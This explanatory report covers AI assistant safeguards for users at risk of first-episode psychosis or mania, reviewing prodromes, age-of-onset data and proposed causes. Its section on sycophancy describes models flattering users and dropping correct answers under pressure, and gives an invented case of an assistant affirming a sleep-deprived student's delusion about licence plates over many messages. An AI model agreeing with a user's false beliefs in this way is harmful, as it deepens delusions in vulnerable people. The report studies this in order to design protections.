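# Designing AI assistant safeguards around the ages at which psychotic and bipolar disorders begin

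## Psychosis, mania and the parts of an assistant's safeguards

Psychotic and bipolar disorders are serious mental illnesses that often begin between the mid-teens and the early thirties. Many people in this age range frequently use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the special protections in these products end at 18, before most cases begin. Whether anything should replace them after that age depends partly on the early signs of these illnesses and partly on what an assistant can do about them.

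### Psychosis and the illnesses behind it

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality through delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thinking. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence, such as the belief that people on television are sending the person messages. A hallucination is a perception with no external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Disorganised thinking shows in speech that drifts from one subject to the next until listeners can't follow it.

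Psychosis has many causes. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, lists schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression, as well as lack of sleep, some prescription medicines, and misuse of alcohol or drugs. A person can have psychosis and never be diagnosed with schizophrenia or any other disorder.

Psychosis is the main feature of schizophrenia. Many people with schizophrenia also lose motivation, show little emotion and withdraw from other people. Psychiatrists group it with closely related disorders as the schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. Bipolar disorder is a mood disorder that involves episodes of mania or its milder form, hypomania, and usually episodes of depression. Mania is a period of abnormally raised or irritable mood and increased energy, with little need for sleep and poor judgement. According to NIMH's *Bipolar Disorder*,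 mania in bipolar I disorder lasts at least seven days or is severe enough to need hospital care. People with bipolar II disorder have hypomania and depression.

Severe mania or depression can include psychosis, and the false beliefs then tend to match the mood. Someone in a manic episode may believe they are famous or have special powers, while someone in a depressive episode may believe they are ruined. Doctors sometimes mistake this for schizophrenia, and NIMH advises them to consider the course of the illness over days and weeks as well as the current symptoms. This advice is hard to apply to software that processes one conversation at a time.

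Milder versions of these symptoms are common in people who never become ill. Staines, Healy and colleagues (2022), in *Psychotic experiences in the general population, a review*, put the projected lifetime risk of a hallucination or delusion below the clinical level at 7.8%. The lifetime figure for psychotic disorders is about 1%. Around 17% of children, 8% of adolescents and 5 to 7% of adults report such experiences, though the figures vary with how people are asked. The experiences pass for about four people in five. Adolescents who have them run roughly four times the usual risk of a later psychotic disorder, but that risk is still fairly small. *Conceptualizing a less paranoid schizophrenia* cites a figure of 7% for the share who go on to develop a disorder. A user who tells an assistant about one strange experience will most likely be fine.

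### How a first psychotic episode develops

A first episode is the first time a person has a full psychotic or manic episode. Months or years of milder symptoms, called the prodrome, often come before it. Doctors can identify a prodrome with certainty only afterwards, because many people with the same symptoms never have an episode. Before an episode, they use the term "clinical high-risk state" for people who meet a set of criteria that marks a raised chance of psychosis. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's *Psychosis Fact Sheet* gives the usual length of a prodrome as a few months to one or two years. Some people have no prodrome.

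The best first-hand description is in *The lived experience of psychosis* (Fusar‐Poli, Estradé and colleagues, 2022), a review that researchers wrote jointly with people who had been psychotic. Its accounts of the prodrome centre on a feeling that something important is about to happen, though the person cannot tell what. Familiar places look strange, and trivial events seem to carry a private message. "A leaf fell and in its falling spoke," one person wrote. People develop new preoccupations, often with religion, the paranormal or science, and find others hard to understand and tiring to be with. They find some of these changes frightening and others thrilling.

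Most people keep these experiences to themselves. Some are ashamed, or afraid of losing a job or being called crazy. Others see nothing to report because they assume everybody has them.

Then the delusion forms, often bringing relief. After months of puzzlement, the person suddenly has an explanation, such as having been chosen for an experiment or having unknowingly starred in a television show since birth. Strangers' gestures and the colours of their clothes now all seem to refer to the person. Often the person is also terrified, distrusts family and friends, and withdraws from them. These accounts come from people who were able and willing to write about their illness, so they are probably more coherent than the typical case. Even so, the relief matters because someone who believes they have just found the explanation for everything has little reason to see a doctor.

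People having a first episode of psychosis, and their families, may not recognise it as a mental health problem. In *Service user and carer experiences of seeking help for a first episode*, Tanskanen, Morant and colleagues (2011) interviewed 21 patients of a London service for first-episode psychosis and nine carers, mostly mothers. Eighteen of the patients had not realised for some time, ranging from a few weeks to years, that they had a mental health problem. Eleven did not realise it until they were in contact with mental health services. Thirteen had withdrawn from the people around them, and eight had actively hidden their symptoms. The carers had put the changes down to stress, drugs or adolescence. When one mother asked around, people told her "he sounds like a normal teenager to me". Five of the nine carers said that nobody sought help until a crisis.

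The sample is small, and the researchers favoured patients who already had ties to community organisations. But *Informal carers’ experiences of mental health services*, a review of reviews covering mental illness in general, describes a similar pattern, in which carers notice changes first, misread them, and turn to professionals at a "crisis point".

People often lose sleep before a crisis. Rogers, Gresswell and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people in English early-intervention services for *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis*. All ten described losing sleep gradually and then sharply before their first episode, and most eventually went several days without any. One said "it was like a switch had been flipped". All ten also linked the lost sleep to periods of mania. Every participant had reported trouble sleeping, and their average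 age was 38, so the study cannot show how common this pattern is among people in their teens and twenties.

### How a first manic episode develops

The early signs of a first manic episode are less distinctive than those of psychosis. Andrade-González, Álvarez-Cadenas and colleagues (2020), in *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder*, reviewed 22 studies and found that the first signs patients recalled, such as mood swings, were not specific to the illness. The two studies that measured the length of the prodrome before mania reported averages of 1.5 months and 33 months, presumably because they defined its beginning differently. In *Clinical characteristic of prodromal symptoms between bipolar I and II disorder*, a study of Chinese patients, about four in five remembered early signs before their first manic or hypomanic episode.

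The warning signs are clearer in people who already have the diagnosis and are about to relapse. They talk more, start more projects, spend more and think more highly of themselves, and their thoughts race. In one study in the same review, nights of shortened sleep preceded a switch into mania or hypomania the next day. In another, 35% of patients and 18% of relatives noticed changes in the patient's thinking before a manic relapse, while 22% of patients and 47% of relatives noticed changes in behaviour. First episodes might well follow the same pattern, with patients more likely to notice changes in thinking and relatives changes in behaviour, but these figures don't establish that.

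A person on the way into mania may also have no wish to stop. People in hypomania can feel very good and productive, while their family and friends find the change odd. *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder*, a systematic review, collects accounts from patients who enjoyed the high and the sharpened senses that came with it; one called it "something I really love". Relatives often assume an innocent explanation at first. A carer in *Lived experiences of bipolar disorder and family caregiving in Pakistan* took the first changes for ordinary student stress, until the young man became aggressive and slept less.

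### Sycophancy, long conversations and memory

A person experiencing psychosis or mania may be awake at three in the morning with an idea they will not share with their family. An assistant is available at that hour, and people fear its judgement less. How it replies depends a good deal on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

Sycophancy appears to come from training. After a model has learned to produce text, companies commonly have people rate its replies, then adjust the model towards the replies that scored well. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) explains that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate. Agreement therefore scores better, and the adjusted model agrees more. The paper cites SycEval, a test of mathematical and medical questions in which models dropped a correct answer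 in favour of the user's wrong one about 15% of the time. In another test, SYCON-Bench, models typically gave way within a few turns of sustained pressure. Both tests date from 2025 and the models have changed since, so the exact rates are out of date.

A long conversation makes this worse because a model writes each reply as a likely continuation of the text so far, including its own earlier replies. In an invented case, a student who has barely slept for a week writes that the licence plates on her street seem to follow a pattern. The model calls this an interesting observation and suggests ways to check. She comes back with examples, and the model helps to sort them. After forty messages in which both treat the pattern as real, a reply that doubts it would no longer fit the preceding text. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a loop in which the user's messages shape the model's output and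 the output in turn shapes the user's beliefs. Models can also state invented facts confidently, and these can look like evidence for a false belief.

Closing a conversation normally clears its context, but memory, a feature that carries information from past chats into new ones, can bring it back. If the assistant has stored a note that the student is researching the licence-plate pattern, the next conversation starts with the pattern as background and no record of how weak the original evidence was. Memory might also help, since a record of several weeks could show that someone's sleep and interests had changed abruptly. It is unclear which effect is larger.

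Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe a cycle of vulnerability, heavy use, flattery and fabrication. They call this account provisional and note that an illness that has already begun may instead drive the heavy use, which then makes the illness worse. Such cases are usually called AI-associated psychosis, meaning psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use. The term is a description, not a recognised diagnosis, and most of the evidence so far consists of press stories and individual case reports.

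### Where a safeguard can sit

A company that wants to interrupt this cycle can act in four places.

One part of an assistant's safeguards is the model's trained behaviour, together with the standing instructions the company gives it. These determine whether the model goes along with the licence-plate theory, questions it gently, or asks the student how she has been sleeping. They form the core of the default behaviour, which is how an assistant acts when neither the user nor the operator (a business that builds the model into its own product) has changed a setting. They cover everyone, without anyone having to identify who is at risk.

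A separate program, called a classifier, can scan conversations and score messages for signs of trouble. A high score can bring up a helpline number or change how the assistant replies. Scanning can also cover patterns of use, such as hours per day or activity through the night. Age prediction software similarly estimates from an account's use whether the user is under 18.

Account settings control features around the conversation, such as memory, session length limits, and prompts to take a break or go to bed. A company can easily tie these settings to age because it needs only a birth date or an age estimate to switch a group of them on or off. If adults control the settings themselves, they have to notice a problem before they change anything, and a user in a first episode of psychosis or mania is often the last person to notice.

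Finally, staff can review a flagged conversation, a crisis worker can take over, or the company can notify a relative. Escalation covers any step beyond the ordinary reply, from urging the user to see a doctor to alerting another person. Involving people intrudes most on the user's privacy, but it may be the only way to reach someone who no longer trusts the advice on the screen. Au Yeung and colleagues also want companies to give families a way to report harmful replies.

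Both papers recommend measures across most of this range, and Olisaeloka and colleagues add that users should be told when and why a safeguard has been activated. Neither paper tests whether any of the measures work. Au Yeung and colleagues say that the trade-offs between safety, usefulness and privacy need study.

The four places can be combined in many ways, and people who accept everything above still disagree about whether the combination should depend on a person's age, on what the person says and does, or on neither. Some would end minors' special protections at 18. Others would continue them into the mid-twenties, when many first episodes happen. Others would give every adult the same safeguards and have the assistant do more only in response to what happens in the conversation.

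## The ages at which psychotic and bipolar disorders begin

How many people an age limit leaves out depends on when these illnesses begin. *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (Solmi, Radua and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest estimate, a meta-analysis of 192 studies covering 708,561 people with a mental disorder. Among schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, 12.3% began before 18 and 47.8% before 25. Among bipolar disorders, the shares were 13.7% and 32.0%. Roughly seven in eight cases of either kind therefore begin at 18 or later, after most special protections stop.

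### The pooled estimates

The researchers included only studies that represented the general population and excluded studies of patients recruited in clinics. Most of the 192 studies were one-time surveys in which people recalled when their illness had started. Another 15 followed people from birth, and 27 counted new cases as they arose.

Some of these studies reported an average age, some a median, and some only the number of cases in each age band. No standard method could combine these figures, so the team devised one. For each disorder, they found the single age distribution that best matched all the reported numbers, and took the shares, the peak and the median from it. They repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty in these results.

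The results are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because the studies defined onset differently and some estimates have wide margins of error. Suokas, Niemi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime incidence and age of onset of mental disorders*, add that the pooled studies focused mainly on young people, which would make the illnesses appear to begin earlier than they do. Their own data come from the health records of 6.4 million people in Finland, where new schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses continued throughout life and rose slightly in old age. Health records can make onset appear later than it was, however, because an illness first diagnosed before the records begin looks new when it first appears in them.

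Solmi's team estimated that the onset of schizophrenia-spectrum disorders peaks at age 20.5, with a median of 25 and the middle half of onsets between 20 and 34. For bipolar disorders, the earliest peak was at 19.5, but the median was 33 and the middle half of onsets fell between 22 and 49.

New cases of bipolar disorder are most frequent at age 19 (the peak), but half of all cases begin after 33 (the median). Each year of age between 18 and 25 accounts for about 2.6% of onsets. Each year between 33 and 49 accounts for only about 1.6%, but those sixteen years together account for about a quarter of onsets, and another quarter come after 49. Schizophrenia-spectrum onsets are more concentrated, at about 5% for each year between 18 and 25, so their median is much closer to their peak.

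### Why studies of patients give younger ages

Much of the clinical literature makes bipolar disorder look like an illness of the late teens and twenties. Bolton, Warner and colleagues (2020), in *Bipolar disorder: Trimodal age‐at‐onset distribution*, reviewed 21 studies of about 23,000 patients. Most of these studies used admixture analysis, a technique that tests whether a spread of ages fits one bell curve or several overlapping ones. Fourteen found three groups:

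| Group | Average age at onset | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 17.3 | 45% |
| Middle | 26.0 | 35% |
| Late | 41.9 | 20% |

Five other studies found only two groups. The last two found three groups at first, but two once they adjusted for the patients' birth years.

In the fourteen studies, 80% of patients belonged to groups with an average onset of 26 or younger. This differs from the median of 33 because the studies counted different people and different events. The average patient entered a study at 43, and someone who will first become ill at 55 would not yet be a patient at that age. People whose illness starts early also tend to have a more severe course, which presumably makes them more likely to be in a clinic when researchers are recruiting.

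Most of the studies also dated the illness from the first mood episode of any kind, including depression, which can come many years before the first manic or hypomanic episode. *Incidence and characteristics of bipolar disorder in middle-aged adults* (Lavigne, Strippoli and colleagues, 2026) studied residents of Lausanne aged 35 to 75, of whom 94 already had bipolar disorder at the first interview. Their first mood episode had come at an average age of 29.0, and their first manic or hypomanic episode at 42.3. The study then followed about 3,600 people without the illness for an average of 11 years, and five of them developed it, at an average age of about 50. This shows that late onset happens, but five cases are too few to say much about it.

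The three groups are also a poor basis for setting an age limit. The early group made up 19% of patients in one French study and 80% in an American one. In a study that recruited on both continents, it made up 63% of American patients and 25% of European patients. Bolton and colleagues suggest treating the groups as broad stages of life, and the data don't seem to support anything more precise.

Research on psychosis has a similar problem. Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, looked for everyone aged 18 to 64 who contacted mental health services with a first episode in 17 areas of six countries. The median age was 30.5. The median was 23.8 in *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, which drew on early-intervention services in eastern England. These services mostly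 treat young people, so their patients' low median age partly reflects whom they accept. Jongsma's figure is too high because it leaves out everyone under 18.

### Dating onset by symptoms, diagnosis or hospital stay

Solmi and colleagues also split their results by how the original studies had dated onset.

| Disorder and dating method | Before 18 | Before 25 | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia-spectrum, first symptoms | 15.0% | 51.1% | 24 |
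| Schizophrenia-spectrum, first hospital stay | 17.8% | 45.4% | 25 |
| Schizophrenia-spectrum, first diagnosis | 11.2% | 45.3% | 26 |
| Bipolar, first symptoms | 30.9% | 68.8% | 21 |
| Bipolar, first diagnosis | 2.7% | 18.8% | 40 |

For schizophrenia-spectrum disorders the choice makes little difference. For bipolar disorder it moves the median by 19 years.

The two rows come from different studies of different people, so the gap between them does not measure the delay between symptoms and diagnosis. The team found no statistically significant difference by dating method for any disorder. Some of the finer splits are also implausible. For example, 30.2% of schizophrenia begins before age 14 when onset is dated by first hospital stay, compared with 0.9% when it is dated by first diagnosis.

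Still, long delays between onset and first hospital admission appear within a single group of patients. *Admixture Analysis of Age of Onset in Bipolar Disorder* covers 161 people with bipolar I disorder, 58 of whom fell ill before about 21. Those 58 first went into hospital at an average age of 30.8.

The age at first symptoms is probably more useful to an assistant than the age at diagnosis, because a person's messages can change long before a doctor diagnoses them. But the first symptoms of bipolar disorder are often depressive. A 17-year-old counted as an early-onset case by this measure may be years away from a first manic episode, and their messages may show no sign of mania.

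### Differences between men and women

Psychosis tends to begin earlier in men than in women. In Jongsma's study, the yearly rate among men peaked at 61.0 per 100,000 between ages 18 and 24, then fell steeply. The rate among women peaked in the same age group, at 27.0 per 100,000, but declined more slowly and rose again slightly between 50 and 54. The median age at first contact with services was 28 for men and 34 for women. By 35, 67.9% of the men in the study had made contact, compared with 50.8% of the women.

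Kirkbride, Errazuriz and colleagues (2012), in *Incidence of Schizophrenia and Other Psychoses in England, 1950–2009*, found a similar pattern across sixty years of English research. Before 45, men developed schizophrenia at about twice the rate of women. After 45, the rates did not differ, and women had a second, smaller peak from their mid- to late forties.

The size of the age gap is less certain. Solmi and colleagues put the median age at onset for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders at 25 in men and 26 in women, a difference that was not statistically significant. For bipolar disorder, the median was 39 in both sexes in studies that reported them separately. If Jongsma's figures are more accurate, any age limit in the twenties or thirties would cover noticeably fewer women than men with psychosis, even though it applied equally to both.

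### New cases each year

The share of onsets that occur in an age group does not give the number of people in that group who fall ill in a given year. That number matters more to a company deciding how many users a safeguard should reach.

The best American count is in *Incidence and Presentation of First-Episode Psychosis in a Population-Based Sample* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2017), which searched the records of five large health systems and found 37,843 first diagnoses of psychosis among members aged 15 to 59 between 2007 and 2013. Trained reviewers then read the full medical notes for a sample of these diagnoses to see how many were real first episodes. They confirmed 84% of the diagnoses made in hospitals and emergency departments among people under 30, but only 19% of those made in general medical clinics among people over 30.

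After this correction, the yearly rate was about 86 per 100,000 at ages 15 to 29 and 46 per 100,000 at ages 30 to 59. Applied to the whole United States, these rates come to about 56,000 people a year in the younger group and 58,000 in the older group, which has half the rate but about twice the population. Simon said in Psychiatric News' *Early Identification of People With Psychosis Linked to Educating Outpatient Providers* that "it's still a prevailing idea that psychosis is a young person's disorder".

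His team defined a case broadly, which probably accounts for some of the older cases. One clearly recorded symptom was enough, however brief, and the team included people who had been using drugs and people with a long-standing mood disorder who became psychotic for the first time. But the records could not include anyone without insurance or anyone who never sought care. Jongsma's team used a narrower definition and counted only people who reached specialist services. Their overall rate was 21.4 per 100,000, and it varied about eightfold between areas after adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity.

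If a company had a million users aged 15 to 29, and they fell ill at the rate Simon's team found, about 860 would have a first episode each year. Because more than 99.9% would not, false alarms are a serious problem for any system that tries to identify those who will.

Yearly rates for bipolar disorder are less certain. Lavigne and colleagues list earlier studies from six countries with overall rates between 4.8 and 28.4 per 100,000, and they found a rate of 12.2 per 100,000 among people over 35. *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025* reports that rates of new bipolar and schizophrenia diagnoses were highest at ages 20 to 24. Service members are a selected population, so this pattern may not hold elsewhere.

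The ages may also be shifting. The University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* describes a study of 12 million people in Ontario, which found that new diagnoses of psychotic disorders at ages 14 to 20 rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000. Liu's summary of the same study, *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*, gives the period as 1997 to 2023. Over that period, rates at ages 21 to 50 fell by a third to three-fifths. By age 20, 0.55% of people born in 2000 to 2004 had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, compared with 0.27% of those born in 1975 to 1979.

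Earlier detection could explain part of this. The increase was largest for "psychosis not otherwise specified", a label doctors use when a case doesn't clearly fit a particular disorder. The rise began with people born in the 1980s, well before AI assistants existed. If the rise is real, the pooled figures from older studies understate how many psychotic disorders now begin before 18.

### How many onsets an age limit covers

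The table uses Solmi's shares to compare age limits. For every 1,000 people who develop a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder at some point in their lives, and every 1,000 who develop bipolar disorder, it gives the number whose illness would begin while an age-based protection still applied. The limit of 34 is the age by which three-quarters of schizophrenia-spectrum disorders have begun, and many services for people at high risk of psychosis use a similar upper limit of 35.

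| Protection ends at | Schizophrenia-spectrum onsets covered | Bipolar onsets covered |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 123 | 137 |
| 25 | 478 | 320 |
| 34 | about 750 | slightly over 500 |

Raising the age limit from 18 to 25 would cover another 355 schizophrenia-spectrum onsets and 183 bipolar onsets. Raising it again to 34 would add about 270 and 190, respectively. For schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, the years just after 18 are clearly the most valuable to add. For bipolar disorder, the second extension covers about as many people as the first, though over nine years instead of seven, and these figures show no natural stopping point at 25.

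The bipolar column depends heavily on how onset is dated. An age limit of 18 covers 309 of the 1,000 people if onset is dated from first symptoms, but 27 if it is dated from first diagnosis. A limit of 25 covers 688 or 188. The schizophrenia-spectrum column depends less on dating, but its last figure may be too high. About 60% of the adults in Jongsma's study had come to services by 35. Including the 123 people who fall ill before 18 would put the total by 35 nearer 650 than 750.

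These figures count recorded onsets, but symptoms often start earlier. If every case had a two-year prodrome, the upper end of the usual range, a protection ending at 18 would still apply when the first mild symptoms appeared in everyone whose illness began before 20. In Solmi's data, that is about 250 of the 1,000 schizophrenia-spectrum cases, twice the 123 counted by recorded onset. A limit of 25 would cover about 550. For bipolar disorder, a limit of 18 would cover between 137 and 250, but estimates of the prodrome before mania vary so much that this is little more than a guess.

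Two years for everyone is a generous assumption. Studies that date onset by first symptoms may also have included part of the prodrome already, so the correction would count it twice. There is some independent evidence that many future patients are already struggling in their teens. According to *Prognostic Factors for Adulthood Psychosis in Adolescent Psychiatry Services*, a Finnish study, up to half of all psychotic disorders arise in people who had attended adolescent psychiatry services. However, they may have gone for anxiety or some other problem rather than for early signs of psychosis.

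Even where the correction holds, it supports an age limit of 18 less strongly than the doubled figure suggests. If someone has their first strange ideas at 17 and their first episode at 19, the protection covers them while their symptoms are mild and easy to mistake for ordinary adolescence, but it ends on their 18th birthday, at least a year before the episode.

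## Why these illnesses begin in adolescence and early adulthood

Nobody has a complete explanation for why new cases of psychotic and bipolar disorders are most frequent at around age 20. Most explanations combine a still-maturing brain with risk factors that tend to appear in the same years, such as cannabis use, short sleep and moving away from home. How much each contributes matters for safeguards. If a maturing brain is easier to harm, the same risk factor does more damage at 20 than at 45. But if the difference is only that young adults encounter more risk factors, a 45-year-old exposed to the same ones may be in just as much danger.

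### Synaptic pruning and the prefrontal cortex

Nerve cells pass signals to each other through junctions called synapses. The density of synapses falls by about 40% from childhood through adolescence, according to *The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia version III* (Howes and Onwordi, 2023). This loss, called pruning, happens in everyone.

In 1982 the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg proposed that schizophrenia comes from a fault in synaptic pruning. He had noticed that several features of the brain decline together in the teens, including the size of its electrical waves, its energy use and its ability to recover from injury. The number of synapses also seemed to fall over this period, and schizophrenia tends to appear soon afterwards. Feinberg left open whether the brain removed too many synapses, too few or the wrong ones.

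This idea was based on very little data. According to *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment*, the study that Feinberg drew on had only one brain from between the ages of 7 and 25, and one from between 25 and 50. Its author could say only that the decline happened sometime between ages 2 and 16. Later postmortem studies suggest that pruning continues into the twenties in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning, judgement and self-control. That timing fits much better with an illness whose onset peaks at about age 20.

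Howes and Onwordi use the same curve to explain why schizophrenia is rare in children. While the brain is still gaining synapses overall, new growth makes up for those removed by mistake. Once removal outpaces growth in adolescence, new synapses no longer offset excessive pruning. A few children do develop schizophrenia, which seems to contradict the theory. According to *Schizophrenia*, a review of how the prefrontal cortex develops, these children lose grey matter unusually fast and may have a rare, severe form of the same fault. This may be right, but a theory that can so easily explain both the rarity of childhood cases and the exceptions is hard to disprove.

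### The C4 gene and scans of living patients

Everyone's brain prunes synapses, so the theory needs a reason why some people lose too many. Sekar, Bialas and colleagues (2016), in *Schizophrenia risk from complex variation of complement component 4*, found a candidate in the C4 genes. These genes make proteins of the complement system, which marks germs and debris for the immune system to remove. In the brain, complement proteins also mark synapses, which immune cells called microglia then swallow.

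People carry different numbers and forms of the C4 genes. In a comparison of 28,799 people with schizophrenia and 35,986 without it, risk rose with how much of one protein, C4A, each form leads the brain to make. In brain tissue from 35 people with schizophrenia who had died, C4A genes were about 1.4 times as active as in tissue from 70 people without the illness. Mice without C4 pruned fewer synapses than normal mice.

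C4 variants have only a small effect on any one person's risk. Among the four common forms, the riskiest raises the chance of schizophrenia by 27% compared with the safest, which would turn a lifetime risk of 1% into about 1.3%. Howes and Onwordi note that a genetic study of mostly East Asian people did not find the association. The mouse experiments examined connections from the eye in very young animals, not the prefrontal cortex in adolescents. A person has the same C4 genes at 5, 20 and 60, so the genes can explain the timing of onset only in combination with the way pruning changes with age.

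*A vicious cycle of microglial dysfunction* describes a later experiment that bears more directly on the age of onset, using mice that make extra C4A. These mice are largely normal early in life, but in adolescence their prefrontal cortex loses dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses sit. Problems with thinking and social behaviour appear at about the same time. In mice, at least, a fault present from birth can have little visible effect until adolescence.

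Evidence about synapses in living people comes mainly from PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer that attaches to SV2A, a protein in nerve endings. A weaker signal suggests fewer synapses. In the first scans, the signal was weaker in patients who had been ill for years and were taking medicine, so the scans could not show whether the loss came before or after the illness began.

Two newer studies looked at earlier stages. In *The relationship between cortical synaptic terminal density marker SV2A and glutamate*, Onwordi, Whitehurst and colleagues (2025) scanned 21 patients from first-episode services who were not taking antipsychotics and 19 healthy volunteers. The patients' signal was about 10% lower in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, but not significantly lower in the hippocampus. In *Stress and synaptic density in psychosis and clinical high risk*,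 Blasco, Aji and colleagues (2026) scanned 78 people in Montreal and found lower synaptic density in the clinical groups, which included 32 people at clinical high risk of psychosis.

The deficit therefore seems to exist close to onset and perhaps before it, but it is unclear whether pruning caused it. *SV2A is expressed in synapse subpopulations in mouse and human brain* reports that some synapses lack the protein, so a scan can exaggerate a loss or miss one. A single scan also cannot distinguish synapses pruned at 17 from synapses that never formed. Researchers would need to follow the same people through their teens, and they still have no good way to track individual synapses in a living person.

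### Dopamine and aberrant salience

To explain how losing synapses could make someone believe that licence plates carry a message, most researchers turn to dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn which events matter. Howes and Onwordi propose that the loss of synapses upsets the balance between excitation and inhibition in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex would then lose some of its control over dopamine cells deeper in the brain, which would become overactive. In rodents, the drug ketamine disrupts this balance and raises dopamine activity. Patients with schizophrenia also show a raised capacity to make dopamine. But Howes and Onwordi acknowledge that nobody had tested the proposed connection between the changes in the cortex and the changes in dopamine in living people.

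In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed the best-known account of what the extra dopamine does. A burst of dopamine normally makes an event stand out as important, a quality called salience. If the cells release dopamine at the wrong moments, neutral events stand out too, which Kapur called aberrant salience. A stranger's cough or the number on a passing car seems to matter enormously, and the person cannot say why. After weeks or months of such moments, the person forms a delusion to explain them. Kapur's theory closely matches the first-hand accounts that Fusar-Poli and colleagues collected.

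The theory would also explain why patients taking antipsychotic medicines often report at first that a belief bothers them less, and give it up only later, if at all. These medicines block dopamine receptors. On Kapur's account, this stops new events from seeming significant but does not erase the explanation a person has already formed.

Dopamine is probably only part of the explanation. Up to 20% of patients with schizophrenia improve little even after two standard antipsychotics and clozapine, the medicine doctors usually prescribe when others fail. Experiments that try to measure aberrant salience directly, for example by testing how people respond to irrelevant cues, have given mixed results. The theory also doesn't explain the age of onset. It describes how psychosis might develop at 20 or at 60, so pruning or outside pressures have to account for the timing.

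### Sleep, reward and the first mania

Most of this research concerns schizophrenia, and it is unclear whether bipolar disorder involves the same loss of synapses. Explanations of mania more often begin with sleep.

During puberty the body clock, which sets when a person feels sleepy and alert, shifts later. People's natural sleeping hours are latest at around 20 and then slowly move earlier. Lectures and jobs still start in the morning, so many people this age sleep too little during the week and keep irregular hours. People with bipolar disorder tend to have late and irregular rhythms even between episodes, which may mean that their clocks adjust poorly to disruption. However, nearly everyone's clock shifts in adolescence, and very few people become manic.

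Some of the most direct evidence that lost sleep can bring on mania comes from the use of sleep deprivation to treat depression. Staying awake all night often lifts a depressed person's mood for a day or so. Colombo and colleagues tried this treatment with 206 patients who had bipolar depression, and reported in 1999 that about 5% became manic and another 6% hypomanic. Some of them would probably have done so without the treatment. All the patients already had bipolar disorder, so the study cannot show that a sleepless week starts the illness in someone who has never had an episode.

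Outside a hospital, it is harder to tell whether sleep loss is causing mania or resulting from it, because needing little sleep is one of the first signs of mania. Sleep loss and mania can also worsen each other. A student who stays up to finish an essay may feel unusually energetic the next day, see no reason to go to bed, and feel even more energetic after staying up again.

Sensitivity to reward may also contribute. Adolescents tend to respond strongly to praise, status and new experiences, and some respond much more strongly than others. In one theory, people prone to bipolar disorder react to the prospect of success with more and more energy and ambition, which collapse when they fail. Alloy and colleagues followed teenagers without a bipolar disorder and reported in 2012 that those who were highly sensitive to reward were more likely to develop one than those who were moderately sensitive.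 They counted milder conditions as well as full bipolar disorder. High sensitivity to reward could just as easily be an early feature of the illness as a cause.

In many people, bipolar disorder begins before the first mania, often with depression years earlier. Early depression might make later mania more likely, perhaps by disturbing sleep, or the same underlying vulnerability might cause both, with depression appearing first. Antidepressants also seem to trigger mania in some people, which makes it harder to tell these explanations apart.

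However, depression in a teenager is a poor predictor of what will follow. Young-Wolff, Cortez and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent Cannabis Use and Risk of Psychotic, Bipolar, Depressive, and Anxiety Disorders*, followed about 463,000 adolescents in a Californian health system. Doctors diagnosed 62,137 new cases of depression and 4,061 of bipolar disorder, a ratio of about fifteen to one.

### Cannabis, age and sex

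Cannabis is the outside influence with the most data. *Association between cannabis use disorder and schizophrenia stronger in young males* (Hjorthøj, Compton and colleagues, 2023) used Danish national registers covering 6.9 million people between 1972 and 2021, of whom 45,327 developed schizophrenia. It compared people with and without a diagnosis of cannabis use disorder, meaning use that has become harmful or hard to control.

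| Group | Rate of schizophrenia with cannabis use disorder, compared with the rate without it |
|---|---|
| Men, all ages from 16 to 49 | 2.42 times |
| Women, all ages from 16 to 49 | 2.02 times |
| Men aged 16–20 | 3.84 times |
| Women aged 16–20 | 1.81 times |
| Men aged 21–25 | 2.58 times |

From age 26 onwards, the association between cannabis use disorder and schizophrenia was about equally strong in men and women. If the association is causal, preventing cannabis use disorder would have avoided about 15% of new schizophrenia cases among Danish men in 2021 and about 4% among women.

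These ratios depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, people with cannabis use disorder developed schizophrenia at 30 times the rate of others. Adjusting for other drug use, parents' illnesses and the person's other psychiatric diagnoses reduced this to 2.3 times, with the psychiatric diagnoses accounting for most of the reduction. Hjorthøj and colleagues think this adjustment was excessive, because some of those diagnoses may be steps between cannabis use and schizophrenia. But 2.3 may also be too high. Shared genes could raise the risk of both conditions, people with early symptoms may use cannabis to feel better, and tobacco use may explain part of the association. *Factors Moderating the Association between Cannabis Use and Psychosis Risk* describes a study in which adolescents who used cannabis frequently had 48% higher odds of later psychotic experiences, but only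 a non-significant 20% higher after adjustment for tobacco.

The age bands refer to a person's age during the period at risk of schizophrenia, which can be years after the cannabis problem began. A man who smoked cannabis heavily at 17 and fell ill at 24 counts in the band for 21 to 25. The fall from 3.84 to 2.58 therefore does not directly compare cannabis use at 17 with use at 24.

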